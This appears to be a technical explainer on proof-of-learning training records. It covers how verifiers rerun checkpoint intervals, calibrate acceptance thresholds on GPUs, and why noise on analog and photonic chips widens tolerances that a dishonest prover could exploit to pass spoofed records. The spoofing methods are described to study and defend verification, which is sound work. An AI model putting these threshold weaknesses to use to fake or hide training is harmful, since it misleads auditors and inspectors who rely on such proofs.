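# Spoofed training proofs and the wide error tolerances of analog and photonic hardware

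## What a training proof is and why checking one needs a tolerance

A training proof is a record that a developer keeps while training a machine-learning model, detailed enough for someone else to recompute parts of the training and compare the results. The developer is called the prover, and whoever checks the record is the verifier. A finished model is a large file of numbers that shows little about who produced it, from which data, or with how much computing. Two companies can therefore both claim the same model, and without a training proof, a firm that pays a contractor to train one has only the contractor's word that the training took place.

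A verifier can check a training proof by running the training again and comparing the numbers. Honest training on ordinary chips usually gives slightly different numbers each time, even with the same data and settings, so the verifier has to decide in advance how much difference to accept. A dishonest prover can exploit this tolerance.

### Training, step by step

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on its weights, numbers that usually start out random and that training adjusts. At each step, the training program takes a small sample of the data, called a batch, and computes the loss, a single number for how wrong the network's answers on that batch are. It then computes the gradient, which consists of a slope for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. The program moves each weight slightly against its slope, so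 that W_new = W_old − η∇L, where W is the whole set of weights, ∇L is the gradient of the average loss over the batch, and η, the learning rate, sets how far the weights move. The change in W is called the update. An epoch is one full pass through the data, and a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

For example, training a modestly sized image classifier on 50,000 pictures in batches of 128 takes 390 steps per epoch, or 78,000 steps over 200 epochs.

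A training proof is possible because the weights after each step depend only on the weights before it, the batch and the settings (plus, for many training methods, some running averages that the program saves with the weights). Anyone who has these can redo steps 40,000 to 40,012 without redoing the 40,000 steps before them.

### Recording the run and rerunning pieces of it

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) built a protocol on this property in *Proof-of-Learning*. They designed it for ownership disputes over models that may have been stolen, and for training outsourced to workers whom the model's owner does not trust.

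The prover saves the weights every k steps, where k is the checkpointing interval. It also saves the indices of the data points in every batch, a signature of those data points (a short code computed from them, which different data would not match), and settings such as the learning rate. The prover encrypts all this so that only the verifier can read it, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp, which stops a thief from copying the record and claiming to have had it first. A prover with private data may withhold the data until someone asks for a check. In that case, the data signatures stop a cheat from submitting a record first and making up a dataset to fit it later.

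The verifier first checks the starting weights. If the prover claims a random start, the verifier runs a statistical test of whether the weights look like draws from the claimed distribution. The test is sensitive. In experiments by Jia and colleagues, the smaller network failed it after seven updates on average, and the larger one after a single update. If the prover started from an existing model, that model needs its own training proof.

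Then comes the rerun. For each epoch the verifier measures the distance between every pair of neighbouring checkpoints, ranks the distances, and picks the Q largest. For each of these the verifier confirms the data signatures, loads the recorded checkpoint that opens the interval, and carries out the k steps with the recorded batches and settings. This gives the verifier's own version, W′, of the weights that the record gives as W. The verifier accepts the interval if

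d(W, W′) ≤ δ

where d is a measure of distance between two sets of weights, for example the square root of the summed squared differences, and δ is the threshold. One interval over the threshold fails the whole proof.

The verifier redoes Q × k steps per epoch. For the 78,000-step classifier, with k = 12 and one check per epoch, that is 2,400 steps, about 3% of the training. The prover has to store about 6,500 checkpoints. If the prover saved only once per epoch, as developers commonly do anyway, it would store 200, but the verifier would then have to rerun the entire training to do one check per epoch.

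Jia and colleagues chose to check the largest updates because they reasoned that honest updates tend to be small, so a splice or a shortcut should show up as an unusually big jump. They acknowledged that this fixed rule is predictable and that a prover who knew Q could get around it, and they suggested using a larger Q or adding some randomly chosen checks. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026), a framework for scientists who verify one another's training runs, chooses all its checks at random. The prover publishes a commitment to each epoch's checkpoints, and the verifier then selects the intervals using random numbers generated only after the commitment is published.

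### Why an honest rerun misses

Even if both parties are honest, W and W′ will usually differ. On digital chips, the reason is rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits and rounds after each addition, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). *DTX* (2026), which describes a chip for training AI models, explains that the value of a long sum therefore depends on the order of the additions. GPUs, the graphics processors that do most training, split such sums over many parallel units, and the order can change between runs or between chip models.

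A discrepancy in the last digit affects the next gradient and every later step. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), which concerns audits of fine-tuning and inference on proprietary models, reports tests in which the error rose as the recomputed stretch got longer. Jia and colleagues model this effect by adding a random term to every update. Under that assumption, the entropy of the training run, a measure of how many paths it could have taken, grows in proportion to the number of steps, so the number of possible paths grows exponentially. Consistent with this, they found that rerunning the classifier's training from start to finish left the verifier almost as far from the recorded model as from an unrelated one, while recomputing one step at a time left about a thousandth of that distance. Verifiers therefore recompute short intervals, each starting from a recorded checkpoint.

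Two quantities from the same work set the limits for δ. The reproduction error is the distance d(W, W′) when both parties are honest. The reference distance, d_ref, is the distance between two models that independent parties trained to completion with the same architecture, data and type of random start, but with different starting weights and a different order of batches. Two models that far apart have no claim to be the same piece of work. The threshold then has to satisfy

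largest reproduction error < δ < d_ref

and Jia and colleagues ask that the error be far smaller than d_ref, so that there is room between them.

An honest update that fails a check is a false rejection. One false rejection makes the whole proof fail, so the tolerance must be at least as large as the largest error in an honest update, not just the average error. If an honest update passed 999 times in 1,000, an honest proof with 200 independent checks would pass only about 82% of the time.

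The inequality's upper limit on δ is too loose. Taken literally, it permits a δ just short of d_ref, but d_ref is the distance between two whole training runs, and a single interval moves the weights much less than that. In the experiments of Jia and colleagues, honest one-step updates were far smaller than d_ref. A verifier with a δ that large would accept almost any endpoint the prover recorded. So δ has to lie far below d_ref, and should be judged against the length of the interval's own update. Nguyen and colleagues use a relative error of this kind, dividing the distance between the recorded and rerun weights by the distance the weights moved over the segment. The right δ depends on the hardware, the model, the data, the interval and the learning rate, and Jia and colleagues leave it to be calibrated on known honest runs before any checking starts.

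Digital hardware may need the tolerance less than it seemed to in 2021. Jia and colleagues tried the deterministic settings that software libraries offered at the time and found that they slowed training, lowered accuracy by more than a percentage point, and still left a sizeable error over a full run. More recent work has reproduced computations exactly. *OPEN-1B* (2026), a training run designed for outside audit, fixed the order of the whole computation, including how the machines in the cluster add up their gradients, so that a single device can replay the run bit for bit. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the matrix multiplications of several NVIDIA GPU generations exactly on an ordinary processor. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a system for auditing fine-tuning that a customer has outsourced, drops δ and requires an exact match, on the grounds that a dishonest trainer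 can shift the model unnoticed within any tolerance. Its exact replay has so far worked in the matching environments that its developers tested.

There is a reasonable case for allowing a tolerance instead of requiring an exact match. A chip that adds in no fixed order can match a reference exactly only if the reference copies the chip's internal ordering, and then, according to *DTX*, a mistake common to both passes as a perfect match. A looser comparison against an independent calculation would catch the mistake. But this argument is about testing whether a chip computes correctly, not about catching a cheat, and it carries less weight where the prover has a motive to deceive. A verifier of GPU training can still choose exact replay, and one who declines it does so because of cost or convenience.

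### What a dishonest prover stands to gain

Jia and colleagues consider an attacker who has a model's final weights but not the record of its training. They call retraining the model from scratch an honest spoof, because the theft then saves no computation. A dishonest spoof is a record that passes verification but took less computation to make, on average, than the real training. They argued that working backwards from the final weights would take at least as much computation as training, but offered this as a conjecture because they had no proof. Nguyen and colleagues note that later researchers have constructed records that pass the check with less computation than honest training.

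In these cases the prover gains credit for work it did not do, which may be ownership of someone else's model, a contractor's fee, or a published result. Nguyen and colleagues worry mostly about published results. They consider scientists who skip the training and submit an invented run, and scientists who tamper with a real run or train on data they were not supposed to use.

That last case points to a different motive, concealment. A prover may have trained on forbidden data or by a forbidden method and want a false record to hide it. Comparing amounts of computation may not expose this prover, who may have used more than the record declares. An inspector who checks compliance with a rule has at least as much reason to fear concealment as free-riding. Some proposals, such as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), would have states do this kind of checking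 by rerunning parts of each other's training. A wider definition of a spoof is more useful for such inspections. It counts any record that passes although the prover did not carry out the training it declares.

In a single check, the prover may submit a fabricated update, which the claimed data and procedure did not produce, or one computed with less work than declared. Either passes if it is within δ of the verifier's rerun, which is a false acceptance. Lowering δ makes false acceptances rarer but false rejections more common.

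### Arithmetic done by currents and light

A digital chip encodes a number as a pattern of bits, while an analog computer represents it by the size of a physical quantity such as a voltage or a current, as Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues (2026) explain in *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century*. One analog design for neural networks, which *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) uses as a test case, stores the weights in a grid of devices that conduct electricity more or less well. Voltages on the rows drive currents that add up along the columns, and the column currents give the product of the weights and the input, the operation that dominates neural-network computing. Photonic chips do similar arithmetic with light, and *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence*, a review by Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2026), reports that designers increasingly aim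 for special-purpose and mostly analog accelerators. Analog hardware is attractive because it is fast and uses little energy, but its results vary each time. Thermal and other electrical noise gives each conductance a slightly different value at every reading. In optical circuits, *Noise in analog programmable-photonic computation* by López-March, Macho-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) traces the main fluctuations to the laser's unsteady brightness, the arrival of light in discrete photons, and heat in the detector. Digital circuits tolerate small disturbances because a slightly wrong voltage is still read as the intended 0 or 1, but in an analog circuit even a small disturbance changes the number.

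Unlike rounding error, this noise remains when the verifier fixes the order of the additions, and even a rerun on the same chip will not exactly reproduce the recorded result. Using a different chip adds another error. Ulmann and colleagues point out that the actual weights on such devices deviate from the intended ones, differently on each chip, and may drift during use, so a network cannot simply be moved from one device to another. A verifier who loads the recorded checkpoint onto an analog chip therefore starts the rerun from weights that are already slightly off. Rerunning on a digital machine removes the noise from the verifier's run but not from the prover's.

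This is still a future problem. Ulmann and colleagues think analog hardware is poorly suited to backpropagation, the standard method of computing gradients, and is mainly useful for running models that are already trained. The survey *Hardware Acceleration for Neural Networks* (2025) suggests using analog arrays for the large matrix products and digital logic for the sensitive weight updates. Photonic training has been done only at very small scale. In *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) computed gradients with light on a 16 × 16 array whose multiplications were accurate to about 8 bits. They trained a two-layer network on 200 data points from a textbook toy problem, and it reached 94% accuracy.

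If training moves to such chips, honest reruns will have larger errors, which will raise the lower limit on δ. There is little reason to expect the upper limit to rise as much, since the length of an update and the distance between unrelated models depend mainly on the model, the data and the learning rate. A δ large enough to accept honest analog training might therefore also accept spoofed proofs.

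## Measuring how far honest reruns disagree

Calibration starts with a training run that the verifier knows to be honest, usually because the verifier carried it out. The verifier reruns recorded steps as in a real check, repeats each rerun many times, and keeps the largest distance.

A rerun on the chip that made the record shows only the variation from one run to the next. A rerun on another chip of the same type also includes small differences between individual chips, and a rerun on a different type of chip adds differences in design. A verifier who doesn't own the prover's hardware has to measure all three. The calibration should also cover the same number of steps as the later checks, because the error grows with the number of steps recomputed.

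The largest distance is only an estimate. If reruns of one update give independent errors from the same distribution, the error of an eleventh rerun has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding the largest of the first ten.

### Reruns on GPUs

Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, made these measurements on GPUs to learn whether a prover could swap training data and hide the swap within the normal error. They trained four small networks, with 1,601 to about 5.7 million weights, on tables, images and text, using a learning rate of 0.01 throughout. They recorded every checkpoint, recomputed each recorded step ten times, and reported the largest root-sum-square distance.

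They attribute the disagreement on a single GPU mainly to auto-tuning. GPU software runs short speed tests just before a computation and picks whichever routine is fastest at that moment. Different routines add numbers in different orders, so a rerun can round differently from the original.

| Arithmetic and hardware | Networks | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, same GPU | LeNet (61,706 weights) | about 10⁻⁸ |
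| 32-bit, RTX 4090 against Tesla V100 | LeNet | about 10⁻⁷ |
| 32-bit, deterministic mode, same GPU | LeNet | 0 |
| 32-bit, deterministic mode, RTX 4090 against Tesla V100 | LeNet | about 10⁻⁶ |
| float16 mixed precision | all four | 4.2 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| bfloat16 mixed precision | three of the four | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Float16 and bfloat16 are 16-bit number formats used to speed up training. Bfloat16 keeps fewer significant digits than float16 and gave larger errors. The number format affected the error far more than the size of the network or the batch did. Across batches of 50 to 2,000 examples, the 32-bit error changed by at most a factor of about ten. A text model with 658,000 weights had larger errors than an image network with almost nine times as many, though the text model's largest error was still at most 10⁻⁶.

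Deterministic mode switches auto-tuning off. It made each GPU perfectly repeatable but increased the difference between the two GPUs from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. This is because each chip then adds in a fixed order, and the two orders differ. A verifier who calibrated only on an RTX 4090 might therefore set a threshold of 10⁻⁸ and reject an honest prover who had trained on a V100. Suliman and colleagues give this case as a reason why choosing a threshold is hard in practice.

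These figures are absolute distances between sets of weights, all at one learning rate, so a verifier can't apply them to another run. In plain gradient descent the update is η∇L, so any difference between the prover's gradient and the rerun's gradient is multiplied by η in the weights. The same chips at a learning rate of 0.1 would give distances about ten times as large, but the relative error would hardly change, because the update would grow by the same factor. A distance of 10⁻⁷ is 0.01% of an update of length 10⁻³ and 10% of an update of length 10⁻⁶. The table doesn't include the length of each update, so readers can't tell from it how much room the error leaves for a false record.

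### Predicting a GPU's rounding exactly

In deterministic mode, the distance between the two GPUs' results is the same every time. Someone who knew how each chip rounds could calculate that distance in advance, or reproduce one chip's results on another machine. Badash and colleagues used this idea in Hawkeye, a system that reproduces GPU matrix multiplications on a CPU.

NVIDIA's chips multiply large matrices in tiles of 16 × 16 numbers. Each output number is a running total plus sixteen products, and NVIDIA publishes only part of how the chip adds them. Badash and colleagues worked out the rest by feeding the chips carefully chosen numbers.

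The researchers found the order of addition by making one group of products very large but summing to zero, and making all the others tiny. A tiny number vanishes when a chip adds it to a huge one, because the chip keeps a limited number of digits. But if the chip adds up the chosen group separately, the huge numbers cancel before the chip adds the tiny ones, and the answer is the same as if the group had been zero. By trying all the groups, the researchers found that chips of NVIDIA's Ampere generation add the running total and the first eight products, then add the other eight to the result. Chips of the newer Hopper generation add all sixteen products and the running total in one stage.

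Another test measured how many digits the chips keep while adding. The researchers had a chip add 1, −1 and a third number, which they kept shrinking until it disappeared from the answer. Ampere keeps 24 binary digits and Hopper 25. Further tests showed that the chips cut off surplus digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

Badash and colleagues then wrote simulators that follow these rules. Over 100,000 randomly generated tile multiplications, the simulators matched the GPUs in every bit.

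This works only if the verifier knows which GPU the prover used, so the training proof would have to record it. It is also slow. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on an Apple M4 Pro processor, so a training step with a thousand such multiplications would take around 14 hours. Badash and colleagues think an auditor can tolerate slow execution because it has to reproduce a computation only once. That is reasonable for a few sampled steps but not for a long run.

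The simulators cover matrix multiplication on three generations of NVIDIA chips. Badash and colleagues leave convolutions, attention, whole models and training across many machines to future work. On digital hardware, every discrepancy comes from some rule that the chip follows, so the tolerance can shrink towards zero as researchers learn to reproduce more operations.

### Random and systematic error

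Analog error is partly random and partly systematic. Random error, such as that from laser flicker or thermal noise in a circuit, differs each time the chip repeats a calculation. Systematic error is specific to the device and is the same on every run. For example, one weight may always come out slightly too large because of how that part of the chip was made.

Suppose a chip should compute the number y. Its actual output is

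y + s + r

where s is the chip's systematic error and r is the random error on that occasion, with a typical size σ. If the verifier reruns the calculation on the same chip, s is the same in both results and drops out of the comparison. What remains is the difference between two random errors, typically 1.4σ if they are independent. On a second chip with a different systematic error, the difference between the two values of s comes on top. If the verifier reruns on an exact digital machine, the difference is the prover's whole error, s + r.

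Repeating a calibration on one analog chip, however many times, will not show how far two chips disagree. Averaging ten reruns reduces the typical random disagreement from 1.4σ to about 1.05σ, but no number of reruns can bring it below σ, because the prover's record contains one draw of noise that nobody can repeat.

If each step adds its error to the weights and those errors barely affect later gradients, independent random errors build up with the square root of the number of steps, while a constant systematic error builds up in proportion to the number of steps. Over twelve steps, the random error grows by a factor of about 3.5 and the systematic error by a factor of 12.

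Drift falls between the two. The error from a slowly drifting voltage is systematic over a few minutes, but it may have changed by the time an inspector reruns the step months later. *LightMat-HP* (2026), which describes a combined photonic and electronic system, lists this kind of drift in the light modulators among the causes of error in photonic multiplication, along with the modulators' nonlinear response, optical and electronic noise, and the limited resolution of the converters between digital and analog signals.

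### Where the error enters in-memory training

Analog in-memory chips store weights as conductances and change a weight by sending electrical pulses to its device. *Making Analog Training Scale* (Wu, Gokmen and colleagues, 2026) describes several sources of error. The currents that the chip reads out carry circuit noise. The chip can't change a weight by less than the minimum pulse size. The effect of a pulse also depends on the device's current conductance, and a pulse meant to raise a weight may move it by a different amount from one meant to lower it.

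The circuit noise is random, but the uneven response to pulses is largely systematic because it follows a curve specific to the device. *Analog In-memory Training on General Non-ideal Resistive Elements* (2025), a theoretical study, finds that these two effects together keep ordinary gradient descent from settling exactly on a solution, leaving an error that remains even after long training.

Some designs add randomness on purpose. *In-memory Training on Analog Devices with Limited Conductance States* (2025) describes a circuit that sends random streams of pulses along the rows and columns of the array, with probabilities set by the two factors of the gradient. The update is correct on average but differs each time. If a digital random-number generator produced the streams, a prover could record its seed and a verifier could repeat the same pulses, but the devices' response to them would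 still vary.

Wu and colleagues do the matrix multiplications in analog hardware, but compute the gradient and run the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into updates, in digital logic. A digital buffer accumulates small weight changes until they add up to at least one pulse. The chip then sends the pulses without checking whether each weight reached its target, because checking takes time and energy and the next gradient will be computed using the weights the chip actually has.

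This suits training but makes verification harder. The controller tracks only the changes it requested, which may differ from those that took place, so a checkpoint of the real weights requires reading the array, and the readings are noisy. The prover would also have to save the contents of the digital buffer so that a verifier could work out which pulses came next.

In a simulated test of a single training step, Wu and colleagues split one batch of 128 examples into smaller pieces and transferred the changes to the array after each piece. The error in the update grew as the pieces got smaller, because every transfer added rounding and writing errors. An honest rerun therefore has to use the prover's transfer schedule as well as its batches.

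### Errors on photonic chips

For error figures from a fabricated chip, the 16 × 16 photonic core that Ren and colleagues built is the most useful case, because they publish the definition behind their precision figure. They compared 1.28 million measured products with the exact answers, and they define the precision in bits as

log₂(full range / root-mean-square error)

Their figure is 8.219 bits for products between −1 and 1. That range is 2 wide, so the error is 2 / 2^8.219, or about 0.0067, which is 0.34% of the range. Relative error compares this with the products themselves, which are mostly much smaller than the range. If the inputs and weights were spread evenly between −1 and 1, a typical product would be about 0.33 in size, and the error would be about 2% of it.

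Precision is higher for whole matrix products, at 9.87 bits for a 256 × 256 matrix, but the error is larger relative to a typical output. Ren and colleagues divide the error by the largest output that each row of weights could produce. With 256 inputs of mixed sign, most of the products cancel, and under the same even spread a typical output reaches only about 4% of that maximum. The error is about 0.2% of the maximum, and so about 5% of a typical output.

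*Inverse-designed meta processing units for multi-task near-field photonic computing* (2026) uses yet another definition of bits. Its 5.48 bits correspond to a matrix fidelity of 0.9776, an error of about 2.2%. This error comes from a simulation of the design, so it includes the mismatch between the designed and intended matrices but not the noise of a working chip. By a definition of this type, Ren and colleagues' core would have little more than 4 bits on the 256 × 256 product. We can compare bit counts from different papers only after converting them to the same kind of error.

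*LightMat-HP* reports relative error over 200 random multiplications for each operand size, calculated as the difference between the measured and true products divided by the true product. The multiplications were accurate for small operands and became more sensitive to noise as the operand range widened.

Ren and colleagues' published error is a total that can't be separated into its systematic and random parts. Two of their results suggest that much of it is systematic. When they held a single modulator at a small signal for two hours, its output error had a standard deviation of only 0.05%, although that test covered one component, not the whole array. If the errors were independent, they would also partly cancel in longer sums, and the reported precision of matrix products should have risen by about two bits between 16 inputs and 256. It stayed near 10 bits. They computed the large products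 by reusing the same small core, so a fixed flaw in the core could affect every piece.

Calibration has already removed some of the systematic error from these figures. For each of the 256 weight cells, the researchers swept the voltage up and down and fitted a curve to the response, which gave them a table for converting a desired weight into a voltage. A second chip would need its own 256 tables and would have its own leftover errors. Recalibrating the same chip between the original run and the rerun could also change the errors, so a prover who trains on such a chip would need to save the calibration tables with the checkpoints.

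### From a matrix error to an update error

A relative error of 2% in each product does not mean 2% in the update. A gradient is a sum of contributions from many examples, and these often point in opposite directions. Wu and colleagues give the case of two contributions, +10.0 and −9.9, whose sum is 0.1. If a chip computes each with an independent random error of 1%, the error in the sum is about 0.14, more than the sum itself. They measure the effect by the ratio

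κ = (sum of the absolute contributions) / (absolute value of their sum)

which is 199 in this example. In a text model that they examined, the average ratio was well above 1 in all six types of layer they measured.

Suppose each of n contributions has roughly the same size and a relative error ε. If the errors are random and independent, the relative error of the gradient is about εκ/√n. If they all shift the sum in the same direction, as a fixed offset in a detector might, it can reach εκ. For a batch of 200 examples with κ = 10 and ε = 2%, that gives about 1.4% for random errors and up to 20% for systematic ones. These rough estimates leave out errors from earlier layers and from writing the new weights. Even so, a verifier needs to know how much of the error is random and how much is systematic, as well as its total size.

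The relative error will probably also change during training. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, the gradients shrank as the network learned. If the chip's absolute error stays about the same and the controller does not rescale the signals, the error becomes a larger share of each update, so a calibration on early steps will understate the relative error later in training.

Analog reruns are a problem because the prover's and verifier's errors differ, not just because precision is low. GPUs routinely train with bfloat16, which keeps eight significant binary digits, so rounding to it can shift a number by up to 0.4%. But the prover's GPU and the verifier's GPU make mostly the same rounding errors, which cancel when the verifier compares the results. Random errors in analog hardware never cancel this way, and systematic errors cancel only if both parties use the same chip in the same state.

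### How far analog training had got by late 2026

Physical experiments were still tiny. In 2023, Pai, Sun and colleagues trained a three-layer, four-port photonic network in *Experimentally realized in situ backpropagation for deep learning in photonic neural networks*. *Roadmap on Neuromorphic Photonics* (2025) still described training photonic chips as challenging. Ashtiani, Idjadi and Kim (2025) then carried out all the training calculations on a single photonic chip in *Integrated photonic deep neural network with end-to-end on-chip backpropagation training*. The chip matched an ideal digital model on two small classification tasks, despite manufacturing variations in its components.

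Ren and colleagues' network from September 2026 had 65 parameters, which the chip updated once per pass through the data, for a total of 80 updates. The published curve shows a single run, which the researchers did not repeat from other starting points. They also ran an already trained small language model on the chip. It classified an average of 90.5% of news items correctly across four categories, compared with 93.0% for an electronic version.

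In-memory training had reached a much larger scale in simulation. Wu and colleagues trained language models of 6.8 million to 123.6 million weights in software that simulates analog hardware, with device behaviour fitted to measurements of real electrochemical memory cells. The analog models always did somewhat worse than digital ones, but they improved with size at nearly the same rate. Wu and colleagues say that most earlier studies of repeated in-memory training stopped at a few million weights, and that those that went into the tens of millions either adjusted an already trained model or assumed precise control over the weights. *Analog Alchemy* (2024), a doctoral thesis, describes in-memory training on a physical chip, controlled by a digital coprocessor that accumulated the gradients at high precision.

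These results don't show how closely two reruns would agree. Two noisy runs can reach the same loss with quite different weights, and developers have little reason to measure errors in the weights if their training method tolerates them. Wu and colleagues used one random seed for each of their main simulations, so even the run-to-run variation in the loss is unknown.

None of the analog and photonic training experiments above replayed the run on a second chip, though other laboratories may have tried it. Nanowerk's *Photonic chips enable real time learning in spiking neural networks* (2026) describes a photonic learning system from Xidian University that uses two chips, but they work together as parts of one system, and neither checks the other. A verifier therefore has only estimates of how far two analog chips would disagree on the same recorded step, built up from errors in single multiplications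 like the 1.4% and 20% above.

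## Setting the acceptance threshold

Suppose a verifier could repeat one check thousands of times on honest updates from the same checkpoint and plot the distances between record and rerun. The distances would cluster around the typical reproduction error. If the prover cheated in some particular way, they would usually cluster farther out. A threshold δ causes false rejections when honest distances exceed it and false acceptances when dishonest distances fall below it.

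If the humps stand well apart, the verifier can put the line anywhere in the gap. If they overlap, every position has a cost.

### The smallest and largest workable thresholds

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, worked out how far the acceptance threshold can move in each direction. Fang wrote the paper with all seven researchers who designed the original protocol, so it is partly a critique of their own work.

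Honest training from a single recorded checkpoint, with the same batch and settings, can produce different updates because noise scatters them around an average. The verifier accepts any update within δ of that average, so the accepted updates fill a ball of radius δ.

Suppose the verifier wants at least 99.9% of honest updates to pass. Fang and colleagues call this share the true positive rate, so a "true positive" is an honest update that the verifier accepts, not a cheat that it catches. They prove that there is a smallest δ that reaches the chosen share. As δ grows from zero, the share of honest updates inside the ball rises without jumps from none to nearly all, so it must equal 99.9% at some δ.

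The same reasoning gives an upper limit on δ for dishonest updates. If their distribution is known and the verifier tolerates 0.1% of them passing, the limit is the largest radius at which exactly 0.1% of them fall inside the ball.

If the smallest δ is below the largest, a threshold can meet both targets, and Fang and colleagues advise using the smallest δ. If it is above the largest, no threshold meets both targets, so the verifier has to relax a target, reduce the noise, or add a different kind of check.

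These results show that the two limits exist but not how to calculate them. Fang and colleagues call constructing the best threshold an open problem, because the noise depends on the prover's hardware and software. Their proof also assumes that the honest updates are smoothly spread out. Bit-exact GPU replay breaks that assumption, since every honest rerun gives the same result, but this causes no problem because the smallest δ is then zero.

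In practice, a verifier doesn't know the average honest update and usually has only one rerun, which has its own noise. If that noise is independent of the record's and equally strong, the smallest δ becomes about 1.4 times as large.

The limits can also differ from one checkpoint to the next. Jia and colleagues assumed the noise has the same distribution at every step, which justifies a single δ for the whole run. Suppose instead that a chip's relative error stays at 10% while the updates shrink from length 10 to length 2. A constant δ of 1.1 is then 11% of an early update and 55% of a late one. Fang and colleagues found that a constant threshold can be loose enough to allow spoofing, and suggest scaling δ with the length of each update.

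The largest δ depends on how the prover cheats. Fang and colleagues assume some distribution of dishonest updates, but a dishonest prover can choose its update deliberately and, in their own threat model, knows δ in advance. A verifier can still set a more modest target, such as catching any record that departs from the declared training by at least 3% of the update's length.

Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, gives a small example of how much the type of cheating matters. The study measured how far apart in meaning two answers were when they came from a chain of language-model calls, document searches and tools. A threshold of 0.608 was set on fifteen questions and tested on fifteen others. It accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. The two groups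 overlapped between 0.577 and 0.651, so no threshold could have separated them completely. But the check also accepted 27 of 29 fabricated answers to the same question.

### Why the average update is a poor guide

Jia and colleagues said that the threshold δ should be calibrated before any checking starts, but they also suggested a shortcut, setting it to the average of a few gradient updates. This average is easy to compute, but it measures how far training moved the weights instead of how far an honest rerun lands from the original weights, and a chip can have large updates and tiny errors, or the reverse.

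If each check covers one step, the shortcut sets the tolerance δ to about the length of an average update. Any shorter update then falls within δ, so the verifier can't tell it from no training at all.

The result is less extreme for longer intervals. Suppose the prover saves a checkpoint every 12 steps, all of the same length. If the steps all point the same way, the total update is 12 times as long as one step, and δ is about 8% of it. If they point in unrelated directions, the update is only about 3.5 times as long as one step, and δ is about 29% of it. On a GPU that repeats its results closely, either tolerance could be far larger than honest error requires. On an analog chip, 8% could be too strict, because honest provers would fail if systematic error reached 20% of each update, the high estimate for a batch of 200 examples.

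If the verifier sets the tolerance from the average update in the prover's own record, the prover has some control over it.

Jia and colleagues also suggested that the law could prescribe acceptable ranges for δ. A legally fixed distance would suit only some training runs, so the law could more usefully prescribe which honest runs the verifier has to measure and how many false rejections are acceptable.

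### From calibration runs to a number

Newer systems set their thresholds from measurements. *OVIG* (2026), which checks outsourced training, starts with a short honest run of, for example, five intervals. The calibrator reruns each interval on several kinds of accelerator and compares the gradients at the end. For each gradient entry, it records the largest honest deviation, both in absolute terms and relative to the largest honest gradient value in that position. Calibration happens before the provider starts work, and the committee that will judge disputes can repeat it because the procedure is public.

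The largest error seen in a few runs is a weak bound on future honest errors. Without assumptions about the shape of the error distribution, the verifier would need about 3,000 independent honest measurements to be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 future honest updates will have errors above the largest one measured.

Many systems therefore add a safety margin. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, check neural-network computations that run on other people's GPUs. They ran 50 sample inputs per model, compared the output of each operation between every pair of GPUs, kept the largest errors, and multiplied them by three. No honest run failed in a test on 1,000 inputs. None failed without the factor of three either, so in that test the margin protected only against conditions that the calibration hadn't covered. (Zero failures in 1,000 runs is still compatible with a true rate of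 up to about 0.3%.)

The margin adds little to the tolerance on GPUs, where Yao and colleagues found typical errors of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵. If honest reruns differ by 0.01% of the update, a threefold margin sets the tolerance at 0.03%. On an analog chip with a 10% error, the same margin would set it at 30%.

A threshold also goes out of date. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) describes privacy-preserving training on a GPU, checked by a trusted processor that the operator can't tamper with. The scheme requires a new calibration whenever the GPU family or the trusted reference software changes. If only the training software on the GPU changes, the verifier first checks whether honest discrepancies still fall within the calibrated range. The limits are absolute and apply to a run of a given length (5,000 steps in one of the image experiments), so a longer run needs larger limits.

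The same work distinguishes two easily confused tests. Rerunning the verifier on the honest runs used to set the threshold shows only that the threshold fits those runs. Estimating how often the verifier will reject new honest runs requires new runs, and *Towards TEE-Certified DP* reports only one such estimate. Alimoğlu's work shows why this matters. An earlier version reported that a threshold perfectly separated honest from dishonest answers, a result Alimoğlu now calls inflated. Honest and dishonest answers overlapped when he set the threshold on one half of the questions and tested it on the other.

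The verifier also has to fix δ before seeing the record. Alimoğlu points out that anyone who sets the threshold after seeing the output can choose one that the output passes. A verifier who adjusts δ afterwards can also make almost any prover fail.

### A worked example with a million weights

A hypothetical example shows how much a verifier could detect despite heavy noise. Suppose a model has a million weights, and an honest rerun on analog hardware differs from the record by 10% of the update's length. Assume the errors in the weights are independent and Gaussian, with the same spread for every weight.

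The error in any single weight is unpredictable, but the length of the whole error is not. It is the square root of a sum of a million squared errors, and in a sum that long the large and small terms nearly balance out. For n independent errors of equal spread, the length typically varies by a fraction

1 / √(2n)

of itself. With a million weights, that is about 0.07%. An honest rerun would therefore almost always land between 9.98% and 10.02% of the update's length away from the record.

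Now suppose the record also contains a deviation that the declared training did not produce, with a length of 3% of the update. Random errors spread over a million directions have almost no component along any particular one, so the deviation adds to the noise nearly at right angles. The total distance is

√(10² + 3²) ≈ 10.44%

The increase of 0.44 percentage points is about 60 times the normal variation in the honest distance, though it is small compared with the noise. A verifier who knew that the noise was exactly 10% would almost certainly detect it.

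The table gives Fang and colleagues' two limits for this example, adapted to the distance between one record and one rerun. The verifier wants to reject at most 1 in 1,000 honest updates and accept at most 1 in 1,000 dishonest ones.

| Deviation, as a share of the update | Typical distance | Smallest δ | Largest δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 10.013% | 10.022% | 9.991% |
| 1% | 10.050% | 10.022% | 10.028% |
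| 3% | 10.440% | 10.022% | 10.418% |

At a deviation of 3%, the verifier can choose δ from a wide range. At 1%, the range is very narrow, and at 0.5%, no threshold meets both targets.

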